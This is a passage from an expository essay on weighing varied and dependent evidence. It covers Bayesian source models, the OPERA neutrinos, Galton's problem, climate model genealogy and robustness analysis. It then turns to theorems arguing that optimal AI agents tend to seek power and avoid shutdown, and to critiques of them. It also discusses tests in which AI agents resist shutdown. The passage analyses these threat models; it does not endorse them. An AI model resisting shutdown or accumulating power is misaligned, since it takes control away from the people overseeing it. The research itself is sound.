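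In the first row, the second positive report from the same source slightly lowers the probability of H. A reliable study would miss a real effect one time in five, so an unbroken run of positive reports starts to suggest that the source is unreliable. With the figures in the middle row, if H starts at even odds, ten positive reports in a row reduce the probability that their source is reliable from 50% to 15%. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, which presents Osimani and Landes's model in full, criticises Bovens and Hartmann's model because, in that model, a long run of consistent reports from one source never raises the suspicion that the source is unreliable.

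Negative reports, by contrast, are stronger evidence when they come from the biased source. In the middle row, a negative report from the biased source is 10 times as probable if H is false as if it is true, compared with 4.75 times for the reliable source. For this reason, we should take a company's scientists especially seriously when they report that their own drug has failed.

According to *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), the region where the thesis fails is considerably smaller than in the earlier models, and the thesis holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. We can check this for the typical study. Even if a biased study detects every real effect, the thesis fails only if its false positive rate lies between 5% and 6.25%. (Osimani and Landes give the upper limit as 21% in their shorter account, but they get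 this by dividing 20% by 95%, which doesn't fit the error rates they start with.) Across all the values of T and F that the model allows, the thesis fails for about 0.7% of the combinations, compared with 15.3% of the combinations of r and a in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

This comparison depends on keeping the reliable source's error rates at those low levels. If t and f can vary too, and we require only that a reliable source reports positively more often when H is true, the thesis fails for one sixth of the combinations, slightly more than in Bovens and Hartmann's model. The better reason to worry less about failure is that the thesis fails only when a biased source's positive reports are stronger evidence for H than a reliable source's.

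### Faster-than-light neutrinos

Which model to use depends on how a source is likely to go wrong. Electrical noise in an instrument may be nearly random from one reading to the next. Claveau's examples of systematic bias include researchers who keep adjusting a procedure until it gives the accepted answer, or who test a drug on an animal that lacks the relevant human biological mechanism. Repeating the animal experiment many times would show convincingly what the drug does to the animal, but the mechanism would be missing every time.

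A shutdown test on an AI agent could suffer from both kinds of error. The agent may behave differently from run to run, and more runs will show how often it resists. But if the instructions leave it unclear whether the agent should finish its task or allow the shutdown, every run has that ambiguity. A thousand runs could then measure the rate of resistance very precisely without showing whether the agent would resist a shutdown it had clearly been told to allow.

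Landes and Osimani report experiments by Collins and colleagues in which people tended to treat an unreliable source as one that reports the opposite of what it believes. If we knew that a well-informed source always did this, it would be as useful as an honest one, because we could reverse what it told us. All three models exclude such sources.

Claveau's main scientific example is the OPERA experiment. In 2011 its researchers announced that they had measured neutrinos, which are very light subatomic particles, apparently travelling faster than light. They said they would continue their own studies and looked forward to independent measurements. Some early critics suspected that the clocks at the two ends of the neutrinos' path were not synchronized.

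Claveau asks what would have happened if OPERA had repeated the experiment with the same equipment and got the same result. On Bovens and Hartmann's model, physicists should have become more confident that the equipment worked. Claveau thinks they would have been indifferent to the second result, because a hidden bias in the first measurement would also have affected the second.

Suppose a physicist initially gives faster-than-light neutrinos a probability of 1 in a million, thinks OPERA's equipment is 90% likely to be reliable, and thinks that unreliable equipment is equally likely to give a positive or a negative report. One positive report has a likelihood ratio of 19, so it raises the probability to only about 19 in a million. The probability that the equipment is reliable falls from 90% to about 2 in 100,000, because a fault is a far more credible explanation of such a surprising result.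 If the same equipment then produces 20 positive reports in a row, counting the first, the physicist should end up about 90% confident that neutrinos can travel faster than light if the equipment's errors are random, but the probability stays at 19 in a million if they are systematic. Positive reports from five separate experiments would raise it to 71%, whether each experiment's errors are random or systematic.

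The random-error model gives an absurd result here, even though r is 0.9 and the variety-of-evidence thesis therefore holds. It correctly ranks two experiments above one repeated experiment, but it greatly exaggerates how much evidence the repetitions provide. To measure how strong a collection of evidence is, and not just which of two collections is stronger, we have to model the right kind of error, even where the models agree about the thesis.

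Claveau's model doesn't fit OPERA exactly either. If two clocks are out of step by a known amount, we can correct the travel time and still use the measurement, whereas a systematically biased source in Claveau's sense remains useless even after we discover the bias. Claveau recognises this and sets calibration errors aside. The model still reasonably describes the situation before anyone found the fault. If the clocks were far enough out of step, the equipment would have kept indicating that neutrinos were faster than light, whether or not they were.

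OPERA's researchers later found biases of this kind. The official explanation became a defect in OPERA's own detector, which no number of identical repetitions would have exposed. Another group, ICARUS, was better placed to reveal the defect because it used a different detector. But ICARUS measured neutrinos from the same beam, produced at the CERN laboratory, so a fault in the beam could have misled both groups.

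## Partly dependent sources and sources with a common ancestry

OPERA and ICARUS were only partly independent sources, because they shared a beam of neutrinos. Most scientific sources are also partly dependent, since research groups buy from the same suppliers, hire from the same universities and read each other's papers. How much a second source adds depends on what it shares with the first, and on how likely that is to cause the same error in both.

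### Three kinds of dependence

Pilditch and colleagues describe a patient waiting for diagnoses from two doctors. The doctors may have used the same test results (shared evidence), talked to each other (direct communication), or had similar training (shared background).

We can't tell from a correlation between the diagnoses which of these has happened. Suppose each doctor diagnoses the disease in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. In half of all cases, something makes the two diagnoses identical, and in the other half the doctors judge independently. The cause could be a laboratory result that both doctors follow, a conversation in which one persuades the other, or a rule that both learned as students. Whichever it is, both doctors diagnose the disease in 72% of patients who have it and 12% of those who don't, and the correlation within each group of patients is 0.5.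 Two positive diagnoses have a likelihood ratio of 6, compared with 4 for a single diagnosis and 16 for two independent ones.

The patient's best next step does depend on the cause. If both doctors relied on the same laboratory result, a new test would give new information, even if the same doctors interpreted it. If they talked to each other, the patient should have asked each of them before they met. If they learned the same rule, neither step would help, and the patient needs a doctor who trained elsewhere. The patient can't tell which step to take from past diagnoses alone, because all three causes produce the same figures. This is why Pilditch and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to measures of correlation. A network represents the causes, so we can use it to predict what would happen if circumstances changed.

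In the experiments they review, people tend to overlook the redundancy when sources share evidence, but judge the effect of a shared background more accurately. People also miss cases in which communication helps. For instance, if the patient will hear only from the second doctor, that doctor's opinion may be more informative after a conversation with the first.

Pilditch and colleagues think current Bayesian networks cannot handle larger webs of communication, partly because we rarely know who has talked to whom, and because conversations go back and forth, whereas the arrows in a standard network can't form loops. The calculations also become unmanageable. Even if each person in a group reasons perfectly and starts with one private piece of evidence, no known method can quickly infer those pieces from what people say in every large group.

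Their main objection is that, as the example of Danny showed, we can't work out from a network how a person should allow for dependence between the people they heard from. Many simulations of social networks avoid the difficulty by having each simulated person treat all their sources as independent. These people count evidence twice and become more confident than their evidence justifies.

A simpler remedy is for people to say where their information came from. If Sue, Janice and Steve each report that someone has seen a bear nearby, we can't tell whether there were three sightings or one. But if they all say that John saw it at 10 p.m. on Tuesday, we know they are reporting the same sighting. Citations can do the same for scientific claims if readers trace them to the original source.

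### One source and two consequences

Claveau and Grenier count reports as varied in one sense if their sources would go wrong for different reasons, and in another if the reports concern different testable consequences of the hypothesis. In their model, a consequence has probability p if the hypothesis is true and a lower probability q if it is false. Unreliable sources are systematically biased, as in Claveau's earlier model.

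Their main example is abstract, but its figures could describe a blood test. Suppose a disease produces each of two markers in 33% of patients, and each marker also occurs in 1% of people without the disease. The analyser that tests for both markers has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 33% chance of reporting every marker as present, and otherwise it reports every marker as absent. Before the test, the probability of disease is 50%. A report that the first marker is present raises this to 79%, but a report that the second is also present lowers it to 67%.

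The second report counts against the disease because it is more likely if the patient is healthy. In a healthy patient, the first report is 92% likely to have come from a biased analyser, which is certain to report the second marker too. In a patient with the disease, the analyser is still 75% likely to be reliable, and a reliable one finds the second marker only a third of the time. The probability of the second report is therefore about 92% without the disease and 50% with it. In symbols, the two reports together have a likelihood ratio of

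[rp² + (1 − r)a] / [rq² + (1 − r)a] = 0.164 / 0.083 ≈ 2.0

whereas the first report alone has a ratio of 3.7.

Using a second analyser makes much more difference than testing a second marker. With the same figures, the probability of the disease after two positive reports is:

| | One analyser | Two separate analysers |
|---|---|---|
| Same marker both times | 79% | 94% |
| Two different markers | 67% | 93% |

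When one systematically biased source reports twice on the same consequence, the second report adds nothing. A positive report on a different consequence does better than that only if

rpq > (1 − r)a(1 − p − q)

The condition always holds if p and q add up to at least 1. It can fail if the consequence often does not occur when the hypothesis is true and rarely occurs when it is false. Such consequences are common. Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which the tests that were better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting disease outnumbered those that were better at detecting disease.

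With one source, testing the same consequence again is better than testing a different one for 28% of the possible combinations of p, q, r and a. With two separate sources, the figure is 18%. As before, these percentages are not probabilities. But with a single source, there are some values of p and q for which repeating the test is better however reliable we think the source is.

This result gives us a reason to be suspicious of a source that confirms everything. If the instrumental convergence thesis led us to expect each form of power-seeking in only some AI agents, we would have reason to doubt a test that found every form in every agent.

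### Degrees of independence

These comparisons treat sources and consequences as either fully shared or fully separate. Claveau and Grenier also allowed for intermediate degrees, and found more cases where the variety-of-evidence thesis fails. In about 28% of combinations, making the consequences slightly more separate weakens the support for the hypothesis. Moving all the way from one source to two always strengthens the support, but small steps on the way can weaken it, and do so in at least 12% of combinations when the consequences are fully separate. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb that is right more often than not, and that researchers should look for a better guide.

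Landes found a fault in Claveau's measure of partial independence. If each source is reliable with probability r, Claveau sets the probability that both are reliable at r to the power 1 + d, where d runs from 0 for a single source to 1 for two separate ones. This gives the correct values at both ends, r and r², but in between, other probabilities can become negative. For example, if r is 2.5%, a is 90% and d is 0.2, the probability that the first source is reliable and the second is biased towards positive reports is −0.03%.

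Landes replaces the power with a linear function of d, (1 − d)r + dr². We can think of this as a probability d that the sources are entirely separate and a probability 1 − d that they share every fault. The likelihood ratio for two reports is then one linear function of d divided by another. As d goes from 0 to 1, such a fraction only rises, only falls or stays constant, so the support can't dip on its way to a higher value. The failures at intermediate degrees of source independence disappear in all the models Landes examined.

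The straight line is the only option for sources that are simply reliable or unreliable, because once we fix how reliable each source is, only the probability that both are reliable can vary. Claveau's sources have three states, which allows other measures, and Landes accepts that one of these might bring the failures back.

Claveau and Grenier's measure for consequences has a related problem. It changes the probability of each consequence as well as how connected the two are, so comparisons along their scale don't hold other things equal. Halfway along the scale, a consequence that should have a 1% probability if the hypothesis is false has a probability of only 0.8%. With a straight-line measure, partial separation would weaken the support only where full separation also does.

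This leaves all the failures that occur without intermediate degrees, including Bovens and Hartmann's cases of random error and the cases in which a biased source's positive reports are stronger evidence than a reliable source's. It also leaves the fall from 79% to 67% and the figures of 28% and 18% for fully shared and fully separate consequences.

### Letting methods vote

Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, defend the use of several methods without relying on Bayesian assumptions. Their model comes from W. E. B. Du Bois's study *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899). Du Bois wanted to know how much Black households in one part of the city earned, but he had no written accounts. He had families' own estimates, the average earnings in their occupations, estimates of the time they lost from work, and the appearance of their homes. He had doubts about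 all four, and based his estimate for each household on at least three.

Heesen and colleagues treat each method as a voter. Suppose there are four income brackets and three methods, each of which picks the correct bracket with probability 1/3 and each wrong one with probability 2/9. Relying on one method gives the right answer 27 times in 81. Accepting the most popular answer, and breaking ties at random, gives it 29 times in 81. The advantage is small, but with more methods of this kind the vote becomes almost certain to be right.

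To address the objection that only one method is any good, Heesen and colleagues consider a case in which one method is always right and the other two guess among the four possible answers. Anyone who knows which method is perfect should use it alone. Someone who doesn't know will be right half the time by picking a method at random, and 9 times in 16 by having the three methods vote.

This advantage comes from guessing when the methods tie, as Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, objects. Trpin recommends withholding judgement instead. For the case of one perfect method and two that guess, the results are:

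| Strategy | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one method at random | 8/16 | 8/16 | 0 |
| Vote and guess if there is a tie | 9/16 | 7/16 | 0 |
| Vote and withhold judgement if there is a tie | 7/16 | 3/16 | 6/16 |

The best strategy depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A guess between three tied answers is right one time in three, so it is worth making only if a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is seldom true of published research, where other people build on the answer, so Trpin's advice seems better for most scientific purposes.

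Critics also object that methods from different research traditions rest on assumptions too different to combine. The voting argument requires only that the methods address the same question. Liron and Nissan-Rozen (2024), in *Triangulation, incommensurability, and conditionalization*, offer a separate justification that covers methods based on incommensurable theories, which lack a common standard of comparison.

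A more serious limitation is that Heesen and colleagues assume that methods err independently. They leave open how much correlation would undo their results, but we can work this out for the case of one perfect method. If the two bad methods always make the same guess, they outvote the perfect one whenever they are wrong, and voting is right only 4 times in 16. If they make a joint guess with probability s and otherwise guess separately, voting with random tie-breaking is right with probability

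(1 − s) × 9/16 + s × 4/16

This falls below 8/16 when s is greater than 1/5, so a modest amount of shared error can make voting worse than picking a method at random.

Heesen and colleagues suggest counting methods as one if they almost always give the same answer. This would prevent the two bad methods from outvoting the good one, but it would also merge two excellent methods, since they would almost always agree too. To decide whether to merge two methods, we need to know whether they agree when they are wrong.

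### The effective number of sources

Several sources that share some of their errors provide more evidence than one source, but less than the same number of independent sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources can be equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they considered equally correlated experts and asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same error variance.

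We can derive the number from the variance of an average. Suppose n sources estimate the same quantity, each source's error has variance v, and any two errors have correlation c. The variance of the average estimate is

[nv + n(n − 1)cv] / n² = v[1 + (n − 1)c] / n

The first term in the square brackets on the left comes from the sources' individual errors, and the second from the covariances between them. The average of k sources with uncorrelated errors has variance v/k. Setting the two variances equal gives

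k = n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

Four sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent sources. As the number of sources grows, the equivalent number of independent sources approaches 1/c, where c is the correlation, so sources with a correlation of 0.5 never count as more than 2.

| Correlation of errors | 2 sources | 4 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
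| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler describe such upper limits as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, call their result surprising because an extra expert whose opinions correlate with the existing experts' usually adds very little.

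If the correlations differ from pair to pair, the formula still gives the value of a simple average when c is the mean correlation. But a simple average may not be the best use of the sources. Suppose three of four sources are exact copies and the fourth is uncorrelated with them. Three of the six pairs have a correlation of 1 and three have a correlation of 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the average of all four is worth 1.6 independent sources. Someone who knows which three are copies can count them as one source and get the value of two independent sources.

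The formula also applies to likelihood ratios. If two hypotheses predict different values of a quantity, the errors follow a normal distribution, and all the sources report the same value, the joint likelihood ratio is the ratio for one report raised to the power k. Four reports that each have a ratio of 3 then have a joint ratio of 3 to the power 1.6, or about 5.8, compared with 81 if they were independent. For yes-or-no reports this is only an approximation. The two doctors whose diagnoses had a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.33 independent doctors by the formula, but their actual joint ratio of 6 is 4 to the power 1.29.

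The correlation in the formula is between the sources' errors, not between their answers, which will be similar anyway if the sources are accurate. We can measure this correlation directly only if we know the truth. We can do so for weather forecasters, whose past forecasts we can check, but not for sources whose shared claim is still in dispute. For those sources, we can use evidence about their history instead.

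### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute in London. In 45 of them, a husband and his wife's parents did not speak to or look at each other, a custom called ceremonial avoidance. In 65, husbands lived permanently with their wives' families. If the two customs were unrelated, they should have occurred together in eight or nine peoples, but Tylor found them together in 14. He inferred that the customs were connected.

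Francis Galton, the Institute's president, asked how far the peoples were independent of one another. Some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make those customs "duplicate copies of the same original". Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem. The copying can happen through descent, when one people divides and its descendants keep the old customs, or through borrowing between neighbours.

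By a rough calculation, if the 65 peoples were independent, the number with both customs would typically vary by about 2.7 through chance alone, so Tylor's excess of between 5 and 6 would be about twice the usual variation. If the peoples instead came in groups of four, and each group had inherited its customs unchanged from a common ancestor, the usual variation would double to 5.4, and the same excess in the same table of customs would be unremarkable.

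Treating each group as a single case may undercount the evidence. A people that has kept a custom for centuries could have given it up, so the custom's survival is some evidence that it suits their circumstances. In 1969 the anthropologists George Murdock and Douglas White published a standard sample of 186 societies, chosen to limit the effects of common origin and borrowing. This reduces the dependence but can't remove it entirely, because neighbouring regions also influence each other.

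### Species related by descent

Biologists face the same problem when they compare species, but they often know more about the history. Joseph Felsenstein's *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) gives an extreme example in which 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. If the two groups' ancestors happened to differ in two traits, that single difference between the ancestors may make the traits look strongly correlated on a graph of all 40 species, even if the traits evolved independently within each group.

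Felsenstein's solution was to compare differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. The method assumes that traits change by a random walk, in which the variance of the change grows in proportion to time. It works as follows:

1. Take two species that are each other's closest relatives and subtract one's trait value from the other's. The difference depends only on changes since they separated.
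2. Divide the difference by the square root of the total time along the two branches, so that old and recent splits are comparable.
3. Replace the two species with an estimate of their ancestor's value, and lengthen the ancestor's branch to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.
4. Repeat until no pairs remain.

A fully resolved tree of n species gives n − 1 independent differences, called contrasts. In an invented example with four species, A and B separated a million years ago, as did C and D, and the ancestors of the two pairs separated three million years earlier.

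| Species | First trait | Second trait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 15 |
| D | 22 | 14 |

Across the four species, the traits have a correlation of 0.96. But the member of each pair with more of the first trait has less of the second. The contrasts are:

| Contrast | First trait | Second trait | Divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −2 | +1 | √2 |
| C minus D | −2 | +1 | √2 |
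| Average of A and B minus average of C and D | −10 | −10 | √7 |

The correlation across the contrasts is 0.73, calculated around zero because the order of subtraction is arbitrary. It is positive only because of the oldest split. Both recent splits show the opposite relationship, so the four species that seemed to show a clear pattern provide one event in its favour and two against it.

The tree also gives the correlations needed to calculate the effective number. A and B shared a lineage for three of the four million years since the first split, so their trait values have a correlation of 0.75. The same is true of C and D, and the other four pairs have a correlation of 0. The mean correlation across all six pairs is 0.25, so for estimating the average value of a trait, the four species are worth about 2.3 independent ones.

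Felsenstein's method corrects for shared descent but not for every common cause. Two unrelated lineages in the same desert may both evolve thick skins because of the climate, and a tree of descent won't show that influence. The contrasts can also mislead if the tree is wrong or the traits did not change as the method assumes. Still, the method gives us a better way to count examples of power-seeking in nature. A behaviour that a thousand species inherited from one ancestor is much weaker evidence than one that evolved separately in a thousand species, even though the number of species is the same.

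### The genealogy of climate models

Climate models also share ancestry, because modelling centres revise their old models, adopt code from other centres and combine existing parts. Pilditch and colleagues note that current models share components, which makes it difficult to judge how much evidence their agreement provides. For example, several otherwise different models use the ocean model NEMO, and a mistake in NEMO could affect all of them.

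David Masson and Reto Knutti's *Climate Model Genealogy* (2011) grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperature and rainfall. Models from the same centre, or with closely related atmospheric components, were often grouped close together. Two models can also resemble each other because both are close to the real climate, so similar output is an imperfect guide to ancestry.

Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler's *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011) addressed this by examining the models' errors, measured against observations of the present climate. They estimated that 24 models were worth only 7.5 to 9 independent ones, depending on the method. With so many models, even a weak tendency to make the same mistakes can cause a reduction this large. In the formula for equally correlated errors, a correlation of 0.07 to 0.10 would be enough.

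More recently, Peter Kuma and colleagues (2023) traced the code ancestry of 167 models and identified 12 main families, whose members often had similar climate properties. They proposed giving less weight to models with many close relatives, so that a family doesn't gain influence just because its code is popular.

Counting families does not give the number of independent models. Members of one family can differ in important ways, while models from different families may rely on the same theory of clouds or the same observations. Code can also pass between families, so models, like the peoples Tylor studied, can share features through borrowing as well as common descent.

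## What a theorem can add to observations

Climate scientists can compare their models with the observed climate. We can't test the theorems about power-seeking in this way, because a valid proof would be just as valid in a world where no agent ever sought power. A theorem establishes only that a conclusion C follows from some assumptions A, so it bears on the world through the probability that those assumptions hold:

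P(C) = P(A) + P(not-A) × P(C | not-A)

If a theorem's assumptions are 40% likely to be true, its conclusion is at least 40% likely, and more likely if it could also be true when the assumptions are false. Hardly any model is exactly true, so in practice the 40% has to be the probability that the assumptions are close enough to the truth for the conclusion to still hold. Whether they are close enough is an empirical question that the proof does not help answer.

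### How a proof can change belief

A new derivation can change scientists' confidence in a theory without any new observation. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra 43 seconds of arc per century, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. The usual Bayesian account doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a rational person gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Such a person already knows what follows from any set of assumptions, so a proof can't change their beliefs.

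Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) deals with this by treating "C follows from A" as a claim with its own probability. Anyone who is certain of A, and certain that C follows from it, must be certain of C. Apart from this requirement, people may be unsure what follows from what, and Garber proved that such doubts are consistent with the laws of probability.

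Suppose that A is 40% likely and that C is 30% likely if A is false. Before anyone has a proof, a mathematician gives a 50% chance that C follows from A, and thinks that if it doesn't, C is still 50% likely when A is true. The mathematician should then give C a probability of 48%. A proof raises this to 58%, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If A were only 4% likely, the same proof would raise the probability of C from 31.8% to 32.8%, a ratio of 1.05. (Both figures assume that the proof doesn't change anyone's opinion of A. If C had seemed absurd, a proof that A leads to C might have been a good reason to doubt A.)

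The derivation in Mercury's case mattered because it connected the theory to an observation. A theorem about power could do the same. If it shows that the instrumental convergence thesis leads us to expect agents to avoid shutdown, an experiment in which they do avoid it becomes better evidence for the thesis. But the theorem may then contribute only by raising the experiment's likelihood ratio, and we would need a further reason to give the theorem a likelihood ratio of its own.

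### Agreement among models

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins asked how ecologists could trust their models when they all contain false simplifications. He recommended studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any particular simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. Philosophers call this agreement between models derivational robustness.

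Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, replied that agreement among models is not evidence. If we know one of the models is true, whatever they all predict is true. But Levins thought they were all false, and it is unclear why false models should be right when they agree. They may agree only because of something they share. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), which defends Levins, summarizes the objection as a charge that he relied on a "nonempirical" form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances.

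The objection is easier to assess with numbers. If C follows from several sets of assumptions, it must be at least as probable as the claim that one or more of those sets holds. Suppose that several theorems share a core assumption with a probability of 40%, and that each also needs a simplification of its own, which has a separate 50% chance of being harmless. Compare them with theorems that share nothing and whose assumptions each have a 20% chance of holding:

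| Number of theorems | Minimum probability of C, shared core | Minimum probability of C, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 36% |
| 3 | 35% | 49% |
| 10 | just under 40% | 89% |

With a shared core, the minimum never passes 40%, just as friends who repeat the same forecast can't make a storm more credible than the forecast itself does. Orzack and Sober are right that agreement doesn't support the core, but agreement still raises the minimum from 20% towards 40% because it protects us against harmful simplifications.

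Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defend robustness on these grounds in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010). They separate a model's substantive assumptions from those that economists add to make the mathematics manageable. Paul Krugman's model of why industry clusters in one region, for example, assumes that a fixed share of every shipment "melts" on the way. This is unrealistic, but industry still clusters when other economists replace it with more ordinary transport costs, so we have less reason to think that this assumption produced the result. The evidence for the substantive assumptions has to come from elsewhere.

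Lehtinen goes further in *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation*, arguing that robustness can strengthen the connection between the core assumptions and the result by showing that the result comes from the core and not from the auxiliary assumptions. Existing evidence for the core then counts for more. Robustness can also show that seemingly irrelevant data bear on the result, as Einstein's derivation did for Mercury.

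Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that exactly the same factors determine how strongly agreement confirms a hypothesis, whether the agreement is among models or among experiments. If so, a second model, like a second witness, adds support only if its result is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, given the first result. It adds no support if the modeller would have kept adjusting it until it agreed with the first model, whether or not the hypothesis was true. Casini and Landes (2022), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, use a case from macroeconomics to defend the value of agreement among very simple models. But they also find circumstances in which robustness analysis harms confirmation, and they link these to recent work on when varied evidence fails to help.

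### States, rewards and power

The best-known theorem about power comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. It concerns a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that moves step by step among a fixed set of states. The definition of power takes four steps:

1. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several next states.
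2. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent maximises its total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its full amount. The number γ, called the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1.
3. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the largest total reward that the agent can expect when it starts there.
4. The power of a state is the average of this value over many reward functions. The average leaves out the reward of the present state, R(s), because the agent can no longer affect it, and a scaling factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1:

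POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

In the main example, an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down, and it can't reverse the choice. The room on the right has two states, and in either one the agent can stay or move to the other. The room on the left is similar, except that the agent can stay in only one of its two states. Shutdown leads to a single state that lasts forever.

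Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In the left-hand room, the state where the agent can stay has a power of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

These figures depend on the assumption that rewards are random. An agent that valued only being shut down would have the most power, in this sense, when shut down. Turner and colleagues therefore group each reward function with its relabellings, which are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. They say one state has more power than another for "most" reward functions if, in every such group, at least as many relabellings favour the first state as the second.

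We can count the relabellings in a small case. Suppose that only long-run average reward matters, so that we can ignore the states the agent merely passes through. That leaves five states, to which we assign rewards of 10, 8, 7, 1 and 0 in all 120 possible orders:

| Best choice | Number of relabellings |
|---|---|
| Right-hand room | 56 |
| Left-hand room | 36 |
| Shutdown | 28 |

Shutdown is best in fewer than a quarter of the relabellings, even though the rewards are not biased against it. The room on the right is best exactly twice as often as shutdown because it has two states where the agent can stay.

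The proof pairs each relabelling that favours going left with one that favours going right. If going left is strictly better under some rewards, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes going right better, because the agent can do anything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left-hand one. At least as many relabellings therefore favour the right as the left. Often more do, because the agent can also stay in the second state on the right, which has no equivalent on the left. The same reasoning shows that states with more options have more power for most reward functions. Both results require one set of options to contain a copy of the other, meaning a part that matches it once we relabel the states.

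The theorem also covers larger environments. In Pac-Man, a player who is caught by a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who survives can still reach thousands of others. If we keep the game's rules but replace its scoring with arbitrary rewards, then under most reward functions an agent that maximises its average reward does best to avoid being caught straight away.

The result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe another environment, again with random rewards between 0 and 1, in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the second move is twice as likely to be optimal. Power is an average over reward functions, so a state can be powerful because it offers much more reward under a few of them, even if other states are better under most.

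Turner and colleagues also warn that their theorem doesn't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. It applies to agents that act optimally and can observe all of a finite environment, but trained agents are rarely optimal and usually can't observe everything in real tasks. The count also gives every relabelling equal weight, although designers try to choose good rewards and are much more likely to specify some relabellings than others.

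### Thorstad's Dreamland

Thorstad first objects that the theorem supports the wrong premise. It concerns shutdown, but he thinks people need the thesis that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents who care about the distant future will accumulate resources at others' expense. Power in their sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent trying to save the whales could also want.

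In the second objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states, it contains 97 of the 100 states where the agent can stay, so in 97% of relabellings the best place to stay is in Dreamland. By the reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents should now choose to enter Dreamland.

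Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible replies, both unsatisfactory. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because we can tell agents about Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting in Dreamland as much the same, they give up the method of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

The second reply can be developed further than Thorstad allows. A goal such as calculating the digits of pi distinguishes between many states of the outside world, since some contain more working computers than others, but probably not between one sheep and the next. We could then say that shutdown is unattractive because few goals depend on what happens after it, while many depend on what happens in the world. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption about which differences agents are likely to care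 about. We make it when we decide what counts as a separate state, so it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent maximises its own values, not relabellings of them. A relabelling might reverse the preferences of someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes greatly increases the number of relabellings that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Similarly, we learn little about a trained agent from counting relabellings unless its training could easily have produced the relabelled values. Neither Thorstad nor the theorem establishes how often training goes wrong in this way.

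### Tarsney's lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a more favourable conclusion with a different model. Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree, a finite branching diagram of choices and chance events. It cares only about the final outcome, which removes the assumption that the agent adds up rewards over time. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities are random, with no outcome more likely than another to be the one it values. An agent's power is the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

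Tarsney compares two positions in four ways:

| How the first position gives more power | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that the second offers, and others | More likely to choose the first |
| It extends the second's range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose the first |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the second's lotteries, and others | At least as likely to choose the first |
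| It extends a relabelled copy in every direction | More likely to choose the first |

The first two rows may look trivial, since an agent can hardly lose by gaining options without giving anything up. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that under a similar definition, birthday candles would also count as useful if an agent could get them without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that the results still have consequences. An agent that prefers the more powerful position will take a small risk to reach it, and the second row guarantees that almost every agent has this preference. With some idealisation, the first row also covers survival, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death.

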